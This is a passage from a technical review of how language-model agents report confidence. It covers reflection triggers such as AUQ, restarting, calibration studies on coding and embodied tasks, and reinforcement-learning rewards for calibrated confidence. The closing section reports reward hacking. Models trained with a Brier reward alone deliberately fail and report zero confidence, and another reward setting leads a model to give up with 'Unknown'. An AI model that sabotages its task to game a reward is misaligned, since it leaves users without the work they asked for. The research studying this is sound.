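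Confidence taken from token probabilities is a doubtful alternative for agents that read documents. In *Beyond Confidence*, Kook, So and colleagues (2026) ran five models eight times per question on four web-research benchmarks. Weighting the final answers by token probabilities beat a plain majority vote by less than one percentage point on average, and it matched or trailed the majority vote in 8 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark. The weighting helped so little because models copy words from the documents in their context, and those words become highly probable whether or not the document is relevant. In a detailed study of one agent, the median run copied 93% of its content words from documents it had retrieved. Kook and colleagues got better results by weighting each answer by how much of its wording appeared in a retrieved document, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

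### Keeping doubts in the history

AUQ also adds each confidence and explanation to the history that the agent reads at later steps. An entry might record that the agent examined the desk and reported a confidence of 0.65 because it could see the bowl but not the lamp. Without this note, the history would list the action without showing the agent's uncertainty.

The Salesforce team justifies this memory with a simple model of how errors accumulate. Let $V_t$ be 1 if the episode contains no critical error up to step $t$, and let $h_t$ be the history. Then

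$$P(V_t = 1 \mid h_t) = P(a_t \text{ is correct} \mid h_t)\; P(V_{t-1} = 1 \mid h_{t-1}).$$

The chance that the whole episode is sound is the product of the confidences at each step, so twenty steps at 0.95 each give only 0.36. This calculation assumes that every critical error is permanent, which is too pessimistic for an agent that can still go back, for example by returning to a calendar before paying.

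The trigger compares only the current step's confidence with the threshold, not this product. If it used the product, a run of steps at 0.95 would trigger reflection from the fourth step onwards. The agent sees accumulated doubt only as text in its history, and the effect depends on how the model responds to that text.

Reflection can also remove the original doubt from the history. After choosing a path, the program replaces the original confidence and explanation with that path's. This loses nothing if the agent has moved to June. But if all three paths had ended with the click on 12 at a confidence of 0.95, the history would show a confident click and might no longer mention May. The 2-1 split in the example would also be missing, because the program stores the chosen path's own confidence, not the weighted score.

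AUQ has a fallback for agents that are given only their most recent steps to keep the prompt short. If the best candidate is still below the threshold after reflection, the program retrieves the full history and runs the reflection once more, asking the model to look there for information that would resolve its concerns. With a window of five steps, the reported gain from this fallback is 17.9 percentage points for GPT-5.1.

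### Results

The main tests used 140 household tasks from ALFWorld and 140 shopping tasks from WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find a product that fits a request. The baseline was ReAct, the standard loop in which a model reasons briefly and then acts. The other comparisons were an agent that rechecked its action at every step, Reflexion on its third attempt at each task, and self-consistency, which sampled six actions at every step and took the most common. The tests also included two reduced versions of AUQ, one with only the memory and one with only the reflection.

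| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Reflexion, third attempt | 67.9% | 30.7% |
| Reflection at every step | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Self-consistency, six samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| AUQ, memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| AUQ, reflection only | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| AUQ, complete | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The WebShop result appears once in the team's text as 42.5%, but no whole number of tasks out of 140 gives that percentage. Sixty tasks would give 42.9%.

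Most of the improvement came from reflection. On each benchmark, the memory alone added 3 successes to ReAct's total and reflection alone added 13. Combining the memory with reflection added 2 more successes on ALFWorld and 6 more on WebShop, differences that could easily be due to chance.

Self-consistency is the most informative comparison because it tests whether extra samples help without any confidence report. Sampling and voting alone produced more than half of AUQ's gain over ReAct on both benchmarks. AUQ's remaining lead was about seven tasks on ALFWorld and eight on WebShop. With 140 tasks, each lead is about one standard error, so the experiment provides only weak evidence that AUQ is better than a plain vote.

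The comparison with constant reflection doesn't isolate the trigger either. The agent that reflected at every step only rechecked its action once, while AUQ's reflection uses an explanation of the agent's doubts, three parallel paths and a vote. A fair test of the trigger would apply AUQ's full reflection to the same number of steps chosen at random. The team varied the threshold, and success did not fall when reflection ran on most steps, so the reflection procedure may matter more than the choice of steps.

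AUQ may also be more expensive than the team suggests. They estimate that it uses about 1.4 times as many tokens per episode on ALFWorld, but argue that each success costs less because AUQ succeeds more often. In the table, ALFWorld success rose by a factor of only 1.17, so each success would cost about 20% more. Where tools are slow, reflection could still save time by shortening episodes. On the tasks that both agents solved, AUQ averaged 13.7 steps and ReAct averaged 16.2.

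The third benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, consists of 100 doctoral-level research questions, each answered with a report. The team added AUQ to an existing Salesforce research system, where it reviewed the plan before any searches began. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, the overall score rose from 50.62 to 51.97 out of 100. The gain came mainly from the insight rating, while the comprehensiveness rating fell slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the reports, and models may favour writing like their own. The team left out the benchmark's separate citation check, so the scores give little evidence of whether the added insight was true.

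### Which tasks changed

A breakdown of the ALFWorld results shows how many tasks AUQ gained and lost. The team reports the four outcomes as percentages, which correspond to these counts.

| | ReAct succeeded | ReAct failed |
|---|---|---|
| **AUQ succeeded** | 84 | 20 |
| **AUQ failed** | 5 | 31 |

If gains and losses were equally likely, a split as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time. The improvement over ReAct on this benchmark is therefore probably real, whatever caused it.

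According to the paper's main text, AUQ corrected 14.3% of ReAct's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures, but these percentages are shares of all 140 tasks. ReAct failed on 51 tasks, and AUQ solved 20 of them, or 39%. ReAct succeeded on 89, and AUQ failed 5 of those, or 5.6%. Read literally, the published sentence implies a net gain of about four tasks instead of fifteen. In the break-even formula, $r$ is 0.39 and $d$ is 0.056, so an intervention with these rates produces a net gain whenever the agent would otherwise fail more than about 12.5% of the time, and ReAct failed 36% of the time.

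These rates compare two complete agents, so they include differences that have nothing to do with reflection. The same agent may also succeed on one run of a task and fail on another. Li and colleagues tested AUQ's trigger without its memory or three-path vote. They used Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop, and allowed one reflection per episode. On AppWorld and WebShop, no score changed by more than 1.3 points. On ALFWorld, Gemma's score barely changed, but Qwen's success rate rose from 52.5% to 68.2% when it reflected during the run.

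The content of the reflection contributed little to that large gain. As a control, Li and colleagues restarted the agent from the same steps without inserting any message. Restarting alone produced nearly all of the improvement, and the reflection added 0.3 points. When a trigger tends to select failing episodes, some of them succeed just because the agent tries again.

The test only partly replicates AUQ. The trigger appears to have used P(True) instead of a written number, and the agent reflected after an action instead of before it. Li and colleagues also left out AUQ's memory because it doubled the agent's output and, in their view, mainly prompted the agent to think one step further. Their result still suggests that the trigger alone cannot explain AUQ's published gains, and that some of the 20 rescued tasks may have needed only another sample from the model.

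### Losing a correct action

The five tasks that AUQ lost show how reflection can go wrong. The Salesforce team attributes most such losses to correct proposals whose confidence fell just below the threshold. During reflection, the model sometimes invented a requirement that the task didn't contain, or took the request to reflect as a hint that its first idea was wrong. In one episode, the agent correctly identified a pen on a desk, but on reflection wondered whether it might be a pencil, went to search a drawer and ran out of steps.

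Two features of AUQ make this kind of loss more likely. The reflection prompt asks for a new response with a new action, which may encourage change for its own sake. The program also takes candidates for the vote only from the three reflections, so the first proposal survives only if at least one reflection proposes it again. A builder could enter the first proposal in the vote with its original confidence, or require evidence that the replacement is better. The team suggests a check for such evidence but doesn't test one.

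Other experiments confirm that the risk of reflection depends on how often the first answer is right. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), researchers slightly edited questions, collected the model's answers, and paired those answers with the original questions. This gave them enough wrong answers to study reflection across different levels of difficulty. Reflection helped where the model's accuracy was lowest and tended to do harm where its first answers were reliably right. On questions that people found harder, reflection kept helping at somewhat higher levels of accuracy.

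The balance between corrections and new errors also varies between closely related models. In *SIRIS* (2026), models judged whether recommendations based on a flawed simulator were still valid, and then reviewed their own judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Terra changed almost as many choices as Sol, but its judgement accuracy rose by only one point, compared with twelve for Sol. How often an agent changes its choices is therefore a poor measure of whether reflection is working.

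### Gaining confidence in a wrong plan

Reflection can also make an agent more confident in a wrong plan, which the Salesforce team calls delusional confirmation. On a task beyond its abilities, an agent may begin with a confidence of 0.5, construct a plausible but false account of why its plan will work, and finish at 0.9. Confidence often rose more in failed episodes than in successful ones, partly because confidence in successful episodes tended to start near 1.0 and had little room to rise.

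Across AUQ's threshold settings, confidence rose in 91.5% to 99.5% of the cases that triggered reflection. This does not show that reflection fixed mistakes, because AUQ would produce a similar figure even if its confidence ratings were unrelated to correctness. AUQ reflects only when confidence is low, so a new rating is likely to be higher. It then allows several attempts to pass the threshold and favours high-confidence paths.

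For example, suppose a model reports 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90 with equal probability, regardless of what it is doing. With a threshold of 0.85, the program reflects after a 0.75 or a 0.80. If it then draws three new ratings and keeps the highest, that rating exceeds 0.75 with probability $1 - (1/4)^3$ (98%) and 0.80 with probability $1 - (1/2)^3$ (87.5%). Confidence would therefore rise in 93% of the cases where the program reflects, even though no action had improved.

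In the log of the search for the lamp, reflection replaced "examine desk 1" with "look" at the second step, then "look" with "examine desk 1" at the third. Confidence rose from 0.8 to 0.9 both times, though neither action brought the agent any closer to the lamp. When reflection finally broke the loop by sending the agent to the shelf, confidence rose by only 0.05. The ordinary agent stuck at the desk reported confidence of at least 0.85 at each of its last seven steps, so a trigger with the default threshold would not have fired at any of them.

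Whether confidence rises also depends on the model's tendencies. In *CritiCal* (2025), models criticised their own answers over several turns. Llama became less confident on every benchmark, while Qwen became more confident. Comparing these two models by their change in confidence would show these tendencies but reveal little about the quality of their revisions.

*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect false reassurance, though it doesn't test this experimentally. The same parameters produce both the answer and the criticism, so a gap in the model's knowledge affects both. An agent that doesn't know that the rail site opens its calendar at the current month may also miss the problem when it reviews its own work. *Wired for Overconfidence* substituted different answers and found that the components inside the model that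 inflate confidence responded to whichever answer the model had committed to, largely regardless of whether it was correct. A reflection that ends in a firm new commitment could therefore raise the reported confidence by itself.

New evidence from outside the model is a better sign that the agent has fixed its error than higher reported confidence. If the agent clicks the arrow and the page then shows June, that supports the correction more strongly than a rise in confidence from 0.55 to 0.95 would.

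### Starting again instead of reviewing

One way to avoid anchoring the agent to its earlier reasoning is to discard the attempt. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) asked web-research agents to report their confidence, from 0 to 100, only at the end of each attempt. If the number was below a threshold, the agent started the question again from scratch, up to ten times. If no attempt reached the threshold, the program returned the answer with the highest reported confidence. In the simplest version, the agent had no access to its earlier attempts when it started again.

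The team tested this on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, a single attempt was right 33.8% of the time. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 52.2%. Restarting when confidence was low reached 52.1% with an average of 3.76 attempts. Showing the agent its rejected answers and telling it to find a different one raised accuracy to 54.5%.

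The advantage was less consistent with DeepSeek-V3.1. On BrowseComp, restarts scored 41.3%, against 36.7% for the plain vote and 38.7% for the weighted vote. On a Chinese counterpart of the benchmark, both votes scored 59.9% and simple restarts 59.2%. Telling the model to avoid its earlier answers lowered accuracy on the Chinese benchmark to 54.3%. A low-confidence answer may still be right, and this instruction prevents the agent from returning to it.

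A restart suits web research because reading a page usually changes nothing in the outside world. The agent buying train tickets could also restart up to the payment page by clearing the form and entering the journey again. After payment, a new attempt would buy a second pair of tickets. AUQ can trigger reflection at each step, including before payment, but only if the agent reports low confidence by then.

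## Whether reported confidence tells good steps from bad

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models report less confidence when an attempt at a long programming task is going to fail. Three leading models of the time, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files.

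A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the attempt would succeed. It made its first estimate before the work began, when it could see only the problem and the existing code. It made three more at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through, with the log so far, and a last one when the patch was finished. At every stage it could read and search files but could not run the code or its tests.

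These estimates are for the whole task rather than for individual actions. Most of the evidence on agents is also at the task level, because benchmarks can check a finished task automatically, but labelling each step of a long episode as right or wrong is difficult.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

All three models expected to succeed far more often than they did.

| Model | Actual success | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
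|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the confidence estimates for failed attempts were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 0.3. Gemini's estimates before starting a task averaged 99%, which leaves almost no room to rank tasks by confidence.

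The AUROCs are also low, which is the more serious problem for a trigger. They are imprecise because each model succeeded on only 22 to 35 tasks. For estimates made after the work, the 95% interval for the AUROC is 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude. The data are consistent with a useless or moderately useful signal, but not a very good one.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterwards, even though the agent had less information beforehand. None of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the agent put the chance of success at 45% and warned that the exact name of an internal setting would be hard to know. After reading a tidy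 patch, the reviewing agent put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

For reflection, the estimates made during the work matter most, because the agent can still change course.

| Model | Mean estimate at 25%, 50%, 75% | AUROC at 25%, 50%, 75% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67%, 63%, 47% | 0.53, 0.51, 0.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87%, 80%, 67% | 0.49, 0.64, 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58%, 37%, 17% | 0.62, 0.52, 0.52 |

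Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about equally in successful and failed runs, and average confidence in the two groups stayed within 0.05 of each other. Claude's confidence dropped slightly more in successful runs (by 0.46) than in failed ones (by 0.38). A trigger with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would probably not have fired early in many of Claude's runs and then would have fired near the end of most of them, whether or not anything was wrong.

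Models' preference for their own work does not fully explain the overconfidence. On 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. The estimates were too high in every pairing.

### Larger tests on coding tasks

Two months earlier, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had found a slightly more favourable result on a much larger set of tasks. They gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python problems and asked each model how likely it was to solve each one. They turned off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the problems better than chance. More capable models did not generally give better estimates. Only the Claude models became less overconfident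 and better at ranking as their general ability rose.

In another experiment, ten OpenAI and Anthropic models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems, and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. Only four of the ten ranked the tasks by likelihood of success significantly better after submitting their work than after the first call, and reasoning models did no better than the others. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task.

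In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. At first, their confidence separated the tasks they would solve from the others increasingly well, because it rose quickly on the tasks they would solve. This separation later fell below its starting level as their confidence slowly rose on the other tasks too. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 became more doubtful. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent for its confidence, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent that read the log and was told to look for signs of confusion. The use of a separate agent or its instructions could explain the opposite trends, as could the different models and tasks. A change in average confidence did not reliably show which runs were failing in either experiment.

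### Overconfidence and poor discrimination need different remedies

A builder can correct for uniform overconfidence by raising the threshold, as with the inflated signal in the earlier ten-step example. But no threshold helps if confidence is just as high at wrong steps as at right ones.

A third experiment by Barkan and colleagues shows that a model can earn more by changing its threshold for accepting contracts. They offered models nine coding contracts in sequence, each of which paid \$1 for a correct solution and cost \$1 for a wrong one. Each model could solve half of the tasks. At first, most models accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses and was accepting about half by the fifth offer. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost everything and earned roughly nothing.

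Sonnet's greater caution improved its profit only because its estimates already ranked the tasks somewhat better than chance. If its estimates had been unrelated to the outcome, half of the contracts it accepted would have failed however many it accepted, and its expected profit would have been zero at every threshold.

Rescaling works in a similar way to moving the threshold. A common method converts each reported confidence $q$ into a new value

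$$\tilde q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,\ell(q)+b)}}, \qquad \ell(q)=\ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are chosen to match past outcomes. Changing $b$ moves all the scores up or down, and changing $a$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. As long as $a$ is positive, a score that was higher than another stays higher, so the AUROC cannot change.

Kaddour and colleagues applied a correction of this kind, called Platt scaling, to GPT's estimates of its finished patches. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to an almost perfect 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58 because the correction did not change the order of the estimates. A low ECE and a low AUROC can occur together when all the estimates lie close to 35%, GPT's actual success rate. The ECE of 0.01 is also probably too low. In a fresh sample of 100 tasks, chance alone would typically shift the success rate by about five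 points, so an error this small suggests that the team fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks.

In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open-weight models answered difficult research questions from three benchmarks and reported a confidence from 0 to 100 at each step. On average, 62% of the runs failed. Halfway through a run, a trigger with a confidence threshold of 0.8 caught 62% of the failures, but 32% of the runs it flagged went on to succeed. These rates imply that it flagged about 57% of all runs. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 57% of the failures, so the trigger gained very little from the confidence reports.

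Raising the threshold to 0.9 at the midpoint caught 96% of the failures but flagged about 93% of the runs. In the break-even formula, $p$ is the failure rate among the selected cases. The 0.8 threshold raised it from 0.62 to 0.68, while the 0.9 threshold raised it only to 0.64. At the end of the run, a threshold of 0.9 flagged about 54% of runs and caught 76% of the failures, with $p$ at 0.88. This was slightly fewer runs than the 0.8 threshold flagged at the midpoint, but a much larger share of them were failures.

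Improving calibration can even make the ranking worse. Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates made before and after the work by taking either the lower or the higher of the two. For GPT, the lower estimate had an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57, while the higher one had an ECE of 0.44 and an AUROC of 0.68. A builder who chose the method with the lower ECE would have chosen the one that was worse at finding failures. Claude's results followed the same pattern, but Gemini's AUROC barely changed. The study used few tasks, so the advantage of the higher estimate may not hold elsewhere.

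Matsnev draws the same distinction from tests on shopping and household tasks, where the agents' confidence was too high to treat as a probability but still useful for ranking. Its usefulness depends on the model and the task, and a builder can find out only by measuring.

### Asking for bugs instead of a verdict

Changing the question might lower confidence selectively, which rescaling cannot do. Kaddour and colleagues tried this by telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs, edge cases and gaps before it estimated the chance that a patch was correct. The new prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models, by 13 points for GPT, 15 for Gemini and 14 for Claude. The share of failed patches given an estimate of 0.7 or higher fell from 72% to 45%.

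One patch that failed was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results on the site OpenLibrary. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further through the program, found that a later function would leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

A drop like that is useful if it happens mainly on bad patches, but the prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost equally, by 0.11 for working patches and 0.12 for failed ones, and its AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. A builder could have achieved the same effect by raising the threshold, at no extra cost. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed patches. Gemini's fell by 0.05 for working patches and 0.18 for failed ones, and Claude's by 0.08 and 0.16. AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini and from 0.55 to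 0.64 for Claude. Neither result is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the prompt may improve the ranking for some models, but 100 tasks are too few to establish it.

The bug-finding review is also expensive to use as a trigger. It took 23.4 steps and cost \$0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and \$0.23 for the ordinary review. Searching its own work for faults is already a form of reflection for an agent, so doing this at every step to decide whether to reflect would use up much of the compute that the trigger is supposed to save. It makes more sense at a few points chosen in advance, such as before a payment.

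### Single steps and newer models

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for eight models, newer than those tested above, that controlled a simulated person in furnished rooms. The 100 tasks ranged from waving to cleaning up a stain and then sitting down. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding. The agent had to notice this from the next image and the accompanying text.

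This experiment comes closer to testing confidence on single steps. After each action, the model judged whether the action had brought progress, no change or a setback, and reported its confidence in that judgement. The simulator recorded the right answer. Yang and colleagues calculated one AUROC over all runs pooled, and another by averaging the AUROCs of individual runs. The within-run average matters more for reflection because a trigger has to pick out the doubtful steps of one episode. The pooled AUROC can be high merely because confidence is lower on hard tasks than on easy ones.

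| Model | Latest action, pooled | Latest action, within runs | Overall progress, within runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

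The results range from useful to worthless. All eight models ranked their judgements of the latest action less well than their judgements of which requirements were already met. Four of them scored below 0.6 within runs for the latest action. A builder therefore cannot assume that a current model provides a usable signal for single steps, even if it ranks its judgements of overall progress well.

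Rescaling had an even more extreme effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash than on GPT-5.2-Codex. Yang and colleagues fitted the formula above on some tasks and tested it on others, and the ECE for Gemini's judgements of its latest action fell from 0.20 to 0.0003. Calibration was almost perfect because all the rescaled scores landed in a single bin, where their average closely matched the model's accuracy, but the scores were of no use for choosing steps.

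Even the better AUROCs overstate what a reflection trigger would gain, because they measure how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones, not successful actions from failed ones. If an agent correctly reports with 99% confidence that its last action achieved nothing, this counts in favour of the signal, but a trigger based only on low confidence would not fire. To catch the failed action, the program would also have to read the judgement.

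All eight models were less accurate when they reported progress than when they reported no change, but they were not correspondingly less confident. One agent, told to wash its face and then eat bread, picked up an aubergine and ate it, reporting progress with 99% and then 96% confidence. Another picked up a mop, dropped it when the simulator intervened, and was 99% sure that nothing had changed. A trigger based on low reported confidence misses errors like these, as it would miss the train agent's wrong month.

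The newer models' forecasts, made before starting a task, separated successes from failures with AUROCs from 0.72 to 0.87, well above the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Pro. The gap may reflect better models, but the newer models' tasks also varied more in difficulty. It is easy to predict that waving is more likely to succeed than a chore with several parts, whereas nearly all SWE-bench Pro tasks are hard.

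### Why confidence at the last step looks so much better

AUQ's test results seem to contradict the weak results from coding. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) reports that confidence at the final step separated successful from failed ALFWorld episodes with an AUROC of 0.913 for an ordinary agent and 0.968 for AUQ. On WebShop, the figures were 0.863 and 0.888. These are far outside Kaddour's intervals, so chance cannot explain the difference.

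Much of the conflict disappears when the comparison uses steps other than the last. When each episode is scored by its lowest confidence instead of its final one, the ordinary agent's AUROC falls from 0.913 to 0.667 on ALFWorld and from 0.863 to 0.608 on WebShop. The lowest confidence is more relevant to reflection because a trigger fires at least once in an episode exactly when that value is below the threshold. Final-step confidence shows whether the agent can recognise success or failure once the episode is over, when reflection can no longer change the outcome.

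Li and colleagues found that reported confidence had a higher AUROC at the last step than earlier in the run in all 15 combinations of model and research benchmark. The average was 0.85 at the last step, but no more than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 when 90% of the run was over. Using the lowest confidence so far raised the midpoint average only to 0.62. For finished runs, the lowest confidence gave an average of about 0.69.

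Some of the remaining signal may have little to do with self-knowledge, because failed episodes tend to be longer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, reached an AUROC of 0.787 on ALFWorld using only the step number and output length. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

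The timing of the question cannot be the whole explanation, because Kaddour's reviewers also judged finished work and reached only 0.51 to 0.58. They could not run the SWE-bench Pro patches to see whether they worked, and this lack of feedback may explain their poor results. An ALFWorld episode, by contrast, ends as soon as the goal is reached, so the last step of a successful run completes the task. The last step of a failed run is often the fiftieth, where the limit cuts it off. An agent about to put the apple in the fridge has good reason to be more confident than one still opening cupboards.

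This explanation is an inference, since no experiment has compared the same tasks with and without feedback. It is consistent with results from TerminalBench 2.0, in which agents run commands on a computer and see the output. Li and colleagues measured final-step AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 there for three models. But the models and tasks differ from Kaddour's, and the agents rated their own work as they went along instead of leaving it to a separate reviewer. Yang and colleagues offer weaker support. In their simulated rooms, the average AUROC was 0.78 before the task and 0.80 afterwards, so seeing the result made little difference to the ranking. However, the models could also revise the judgement they were rating, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the result.

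The kind of task also matters. With GLM-4.7, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.72 during coding runs and 0.56 to 0.62 during research runs, so coding is not always the harder case, despite the low SWE-bench figures. They suggest that early confidence means less in research because agents keep abandoning one line of search for another. A low rating for a search that the agent soon abandons has little to do with its final answer. A program that looked for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one change of direction in 87% of BrowseComp runs and 50% of TerminalBench runs.

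On hard BrowseComp questions, the AUROC was 0.49 just before the last change of direction and 0.74 five steps after it. The same increase appeared on medium and easy questions, so difficulty alone does not explain it. The increase may partly reflect that the later steps are closer to the end. Changes of direction are a plausible cause of the weak early confidence, but the experiment does not isolate their effect.

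The wording of the question is a less likely explanation. In the main experiment, Li and colleagues asked how likely the next search was to find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. They then repeated the test with one model on two benchmarks and asked about the final answer, once within the agent's own output and once in a separate call. Confidence was still a weak signal early on and became much more informative near the end. Nobody has tested whether Kaddour's results would change if the agent that wrote the patch gave the estimate.

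Halfway through a run, an agent's log can contain signs of failure that its reported confidence does not reflect. Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 monitor GLM-4.7 by reading its unfinished logs for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. At the midpoint, the monitor's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 against 0.81. The comparison is limited because the monitor was a newer model than the agent and the test covered only one benchmark.

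Li and colleagues also compared AUQ, which acts on confidence during a run, with a version of BrowseConf that starts again when confidence in the final answer is low. For two models on three research benchmarks, restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps. This is consistent with confidence becoming informative only at the end of a run. But AUQ revises a step, whereas BrowseConf makes a fresh attempt, so better timing may explain only part of the advantage.

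## Training agents to report confidence that predicts failure

Few of the models in the previous experiments had any special training in reporting confidence, and their reports were least reliable in the middle of a run, where a reflection trigger would use them. Developers can try to improve the reports through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the model's weights are adjusted to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. For this to help a trigger, the reward must be higher for honest confidence reports than for bluffs, and the feedback must indicate where the agent went wrong. A simple formula can meet the first requirement, but locating the errors is much harder.

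### Rewarding truthful probabilities

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a score. The rule is proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by stating anything other than the true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

Let $c$ be the reported confidence, and let $Y$ be 1 if the episode succeeds and 0 if it fails. The Brier reward is $R = 1-(c-Y)^2$. If the true chance of success is $p$, the agent earns $1-(1-c)^2$ with probability $p$ and $1-c^2$ with probability $1-p$. The expected reward is therefore

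$$E[R] = p\left(1-(1-c)^2\right) + (1-p)\left(1-c^2\right) = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on what the agent reports, and it is zero when $c=p$. Suppose the agent buying train tickets gets 40% of its bookings right.

| Reported confidence | Reward after success | Reward after failure | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
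| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

A reward that looks similar, $1-|c-Y|$, is not proper. At $p=0.4$ its expected value is $0.6-0.2c$, so the agent earns most by reporting zero.

### Rewarding success as well as honesty

If the Brier reward is used alone, an agent that can't guarantee success can earn more by making sure it fails and reporting zero confidence. An agent that reports its true probability of success $p$ earns $1-p(1-p)$ on average, which is 0.76 for the ticket agent but 1 for an agent that is certain to fail.

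Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer, which makes the reward $Y-(c-Y)^2$. A model that reports $c=p$ then earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average, which rises with $p$. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, after removing some of the relevant documents. Compared with training on correctness alone, their reward lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03 and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy was 62.1% with their reward and 63.0% with correctness alone.

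Suppose a program accepts an answer only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold $t$. An accepted answer scores $1-t$ if it is right and $-t$ if it is wrong, and a rejected answer scores 0. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is exactly half of Damani's reward. Training with Damani's reward therefore gives every threshold equal weight, rather than favouring the one a builder will use.

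Models do learn to give up on answering correctly when the reward allows it. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Brier reward alone, and its accuracy on easy mathematics problems was 0.03%, compared with 95.4% when trained on correctness. They also doubled the Brier term in Damani's reward. A model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p(2p-1)$ on average. This is negative when $p$ is below one half, so the model gets a higher reward by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. On the altered HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on easy questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

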